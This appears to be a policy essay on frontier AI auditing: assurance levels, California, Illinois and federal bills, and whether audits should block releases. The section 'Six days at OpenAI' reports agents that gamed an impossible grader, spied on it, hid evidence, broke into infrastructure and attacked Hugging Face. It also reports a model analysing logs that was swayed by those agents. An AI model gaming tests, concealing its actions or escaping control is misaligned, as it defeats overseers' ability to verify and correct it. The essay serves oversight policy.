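*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much outsiders can rely on an audit. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Level | Time | Main access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off; selected documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs, internal safety documents, computing records, staff in several departments | $1m or more |
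| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and their weights, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | As AAL-3, with tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit would catch obvious dangers and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. But the auditor largely takes the company's word for everything else, so it could miss an undisclosed second model or deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best that current practice achieves and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.

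An AAL-2 auditor collects more of its own evidence. It repeats some of the company's tests, checks that the audited model is the one on sale, and compares what staff do with what the policy requires. These checks can expose careless work and selective reporting of good results, but they can still miss problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and they are a weak defence against sophisticated fraud. The paper recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and predicted that it would be practical by mid-2026.

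At AAL-3, the auditor can look into anything and follows major training runs and releases as they happen. The auditor also uses compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips have done with the projects the company has declared. A large secret training run would show up as missing computing time. The audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the company makes an important change. The remaining weakness is that someone could tamper with the monitoring equipment.

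AAL-4 is for a company that may be determined to cheat. Several audit teams work separately, arrive at short notice, and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn a bounty for revealing undeclared computing. This level is close to what nuclear inspectors needed in Iraq. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need it to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. They consider AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 very difficult at best.

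The levels are useful because they stop a company from presenting three weeks of tests as proof that it is safe. But they are still a proposal. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from a bigger market for audits.

The proposal is weakest on payment, because it requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above. Brundage and colleagues do want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that inspects auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

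That seems too late. Random assignment and central payment were both part of the reforms that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. Central payment needs no new technology, so it could start with AAL-1. New York will charge large developers a yearly fee to fund its oversight office, and a state could collect the cost of audits the same way. Random assignment is harder, because few organisations can do this work and not all of them can do every part.

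### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders can learn with a developer's permission, and what the developer can keep from them. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

OpenAI first invited the watchdogs for two days from 29 July, then asked them back twice, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, staying until ten each night. They could read the agents' logs only there.

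Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, while The Indian Express says it was limited to the week of the attack. Both periods exclude late May, when OpenAI's models had already reached the internet. OpenAI acknowledged in its own report, which Metz and Stone describe, that an internal team noticed this at the time and that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The outside investigators therefore could not examine the weeks when OpenAI had its best chance to prevent the attack.

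The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator would want to know all of this, because it concerns the company's responsibility for what its models did. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation arguably missed the most important events. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which he thought was probably a better guide to how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

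The investigators still learned far more than an incident report under SB 53 would have contained. OpenAI had accidentally given the agents impossible tasks. More than 1,000 of them found a trick that earned a passing score, then wrongly concluded that the grading system would fail them for cheating. They shared ideas for spying on the grader and hid the evidence. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face was part of this effort to understand how the grader worked.

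Cotra said the team only understood the complicated way the agents had organised themselves on its last day on site. If OpenAI had held the researchers to the original two days, they would have missed it. A law that fixes the length of an investigation could cause the same problem, so the investigator should be able to ask for more time.

Access to the logs was also not enough, because nobody could read more than 1,000 very long transcripts in six days. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The researchers didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. A different company's model might have been a better check, but using one could have meant giving OpenAI's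 confidential logs to a competitor.

OpenAI deserves some credit, since no law required it to let outside researchers in, and it supported publication of a damaging report. But researchers who depend on invitations have a conflict of interest even if the company pays them nothing, because the company could refuse to let them back in after a harsh report. METR acknowledges in a footnote to its report that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies".

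METR wants more than OpenAI gave it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR proposes having independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents, and be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Voluntary access has already produced useful evidence. In May 2026 METR published a study of models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, which documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. But because taking part was voluntary, a developer with more to hide could have refused.

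### Audits in state law

California has come close to compulsory audits twice. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required one every year. An early version of SB 53 also required annual audits, but only to check whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set the starting date at 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

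Illinois kept a yearly audit requirement in SB 315. It starts in 2028, two years before the date California abandoned. Developers will presumably hire their own auditors. A bad audit would probably matter most as evidence if the attorney general sued, and the state's maximum fines are small for a large developer.

California has since started to regulate AI auditors. By November 2026, Governor Newsom had signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems for safety and risk, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal, which implies that neither law requires it.

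A register would help developers and officials identify qualified auditors. California could also use it to remove bad ones. But a company could still choose the most lenient auditor on the register.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American design is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It had evidently not become law by mid-November, when Newsom was still complaining that Washington had failed to create any meaningful oversight of AI. The bill has two kinds of audit.

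| | Yearly compliance audit | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Revenue above $50m and AI spending of at least $1bn over three years | Revenue above $5bn and AI spending of at least $10bn over three years |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer, which may not tie the fee to the result | The developer, from organisations with a federal licence |
| Standard | The developer's own framework, which must meet federal minimum requirements | Whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
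| Who reads the result | Officials and the public, with redactions | Commerce Department and developer at the same time; the public with redactions |
| What a bad result triggers | Publication, with any recommendations | A written response within 14 days; possible emergency order if the danger is imminent |

The continuing assessment is the more useful of the two because it covers whether the framework is good enough. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed a weak framework may have to give it a good report. The licensed organisation would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held. It would also examine models that companies use only internally, which an audit at release would miss.

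The developer would still choose its assessor, but the bill would require the Commerce Department to revoke an assessor's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The assessor could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. Even an assessor that depended on a few large clients would therefore have a strong reason to put criticism in writing.

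The FRONTIER Act would also have covered the Hugging Face attack more clearly than SB 53. It counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and developers would have 72 hours to report one. After an incident, the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment of a very large developer. The licensed assessor would have a legal right of access to records, staff and systems, and would have to describe any important limit on that access. OpenAI could not have put its response to the May warnings off limits to the assessor, as it did with METR.

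The bill's weak point is that it sets no penalty for a developer that rejects an assessor's recommendation. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about each recommended correction, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The Commerce Department could write rules that require corrective action, so much would depend on how strict those rules were. Without them, a developer could reject an assessor's advice much as platforms can reject their auditors' recommendations under the DSA.

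Fines for other violations could be much larger than California's, because each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that kept an assessor out for 90 days could owe $90 million. That may still be too little, since the new model in the earlier example brought in an extra $2 million a day, or $180 million over the same period.

### A voluntary accord and a compulsory proposal

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so no court could make a company keep its auditor or act on a bad audit result. It might make outside audits more normal, but the companies had already broken or dropped some earlier voluntary promises.

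California's recommendations of November 2026 go much further. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input.

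These are proposals, and the legislature would have to decide who chooses and pays the testers. An order to shut down a model works only if the company can carry it out, so auditors would need to test the shutdown plan before an emergency. No shutdown plan would work for a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

### Can anyone do these audits well?

Some of the most serious objections come from people who want oversight to work. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines a proposal for federal rules that OpenAI published in June and points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model. A rule that depends on such measurements can't bind anyone until they exist. This is a problem for California's proposed cap, because officials would have to decide when a company had reached it.

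Much of an audit doesn't depend on new science. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who can copy its weights, and whether its test environment has a route to the internet. OpenAI's agents got out through a software vulnerability, which a good security audit might have found. Some tests are still immature, so an audit should state its level of assurance clearly, and penalties based on those tests need care. Auditors should still examine ordinary security.

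The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve quickly. A legal duty would encourage people to enter the field, but if it started too soon, companies might hire firms that knew little about AI. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government teams might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That seems right, provided the government can pay enough to attract experts. Government teams would have much less need to please the companies they audit.

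Experts also move easily between outside groups and the companies. By November 2026, Dean Ball, a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, had joined OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53 with Singer, Ziosi and others, had joined Anthropic. Neither was auditing a developer, and such moves can improve a company's safety work. But an auditor who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient, so the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend are worthwhile even though they make hiring harder.

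### Secrets, box-ticking and immunity

Developers reasonably worry that auditors could leak model weights or research. The usual safeguard is to make auditors work on the company's premises or on computers that the company monitors. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict note-taking and copying during its yearly audit. Such rules protect secrets but slow the investigation, as METR's team found when it could read the logs only at OpenAI's offices.

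Technology may eventually reduce this trade-off. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's confidential material, but so far only on small models that were not in commercial use. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, points out that nuclear and aviation companies also care about their intellectual property and still give inspectors access.

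Box-ticking is a greater danger, because audits of online platforms have shown how easily auditors can approve a process without judging whether it works. Khan notes that a yearly compliance audit would not test whether a developer's public report was complete or its redactions were justified. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests, change the scope when they find something unexpected, and treat an unjustified refusal of access as evidence against the company. The last rule would be easy to adopt and would have mattered for X, which claimed to have a risk assessment that its auditor never received.

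A safe harbour for auditors could undermine all of this. Under the FRONTIER Act, people harmed in an AI catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, not for negligence, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An assessor that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, however poor its judgement.

The argument for giving auditors immunity is that no insurer or small non-profit could bear the cost of a catastrophe, so few organisations would do audits without protection. A cap on damages would address most of that concern and still make carelessness expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting auditors who follow established good practice while avoiding a gap in liability. Either approach is better than near-total immunity.

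### Incumbents and conflicting laws

Khan warns that audits could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. The fee alone is unlikely to stop a start-up, since a $600,000 AAL-1 audit is 0.06 per cent of the $1 billion in AI spending at which the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit begins. Delays could do more harm than the fee, because a small company may have only one model to sell.

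Large companies could gain a bigger advantage by helping to write the tests. Officials who frequently update standards will depend on advice from the few companies that understand the newest models. Khan recommends the normal American procedure for making binding rules, in which officials publish a draft, take comments from anyone and give reasons for each change. This procedure is slower, but it makes it harder for one company to shape the rules in private.

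A more practical complaint is that state laws conflict. A developer could end up with one audit for Illinois, another for California and a third for the federal government, each against a different standard. States could avoid much of this by accepting each other's audits where the questions overlap. OpenAI's June proposal would instead have Congress replace the state laws with a national framework that includes yearly audits. Khan objects that if Congress cancelled the state laws before federal officials had working tests and enough assessors, there would be a period with neither state laws nor a working federal system. Congress could prevent that by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was operating.

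### Should a bad audit stop a release?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals differ most on this question. OpenAI's plan would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block the release, and a developer could release the model if the centre missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

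The best case for an audit that only informs a regulator starts with the tests, which are weak. A worrying but uncertain result may justify more questions but not a ban on a product that millions of people would find useful. Staff may also speak more openly to an auditor who can't halt their project. Officials who have formally approved a model share the blame if it causes harm, so they could be slow to admit a mistake.

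A block on release would also not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models internally. Any power to stop a dangerous model has to cover testing and internal use as well as sales.

The best argument for letting audits block a release is that information often arrives too late to matter. The Commission took so long to issue its first DSA fines that a frontier developer would have replaced its model by then. Once a company releases a model's weights for download, nobody can recall them. If an audit only informs, a developer can also release its model while the auditor waits for documents. Requiring approval before release gives the developer a strong reason to hand them over quickly.

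A block that applied to every developer would also remove some of the competitive pressure that weakened voluntary promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because its rivals would have continued. Under a common rule, a cautious company would lose less by waiting, although developers in countries without the rule could still go ahead.

The power to block a release does not guarantee safety. The FAA could have refused to approve the 737 MAX, but it never received important test results. An official who can stop a release still needs an auditor with good access, so the main choice is what to add to an informative audit.

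With current methods, the strongest grounds for blocking a release are failures that an auditor can establish without predicting a catastrophe. Officials could delay a release because the developer skipped a required test, refused the auditor access or left its model weights poorly protected. The developer would know how to end the delay, and a court could check whether the failure had occurred. Officials would need more discretion to act on a disputed forecast of what a model might do, and their mistakes would be harder to correct.

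The FRONTIER Act instead gives the Commerce Secretary power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor who finds such a risk must refer it within 72 hours. The power covers the right activities, but the threshold is high because the bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. The Secretary might well have decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet it, even while the agents were still inside another company's systems.
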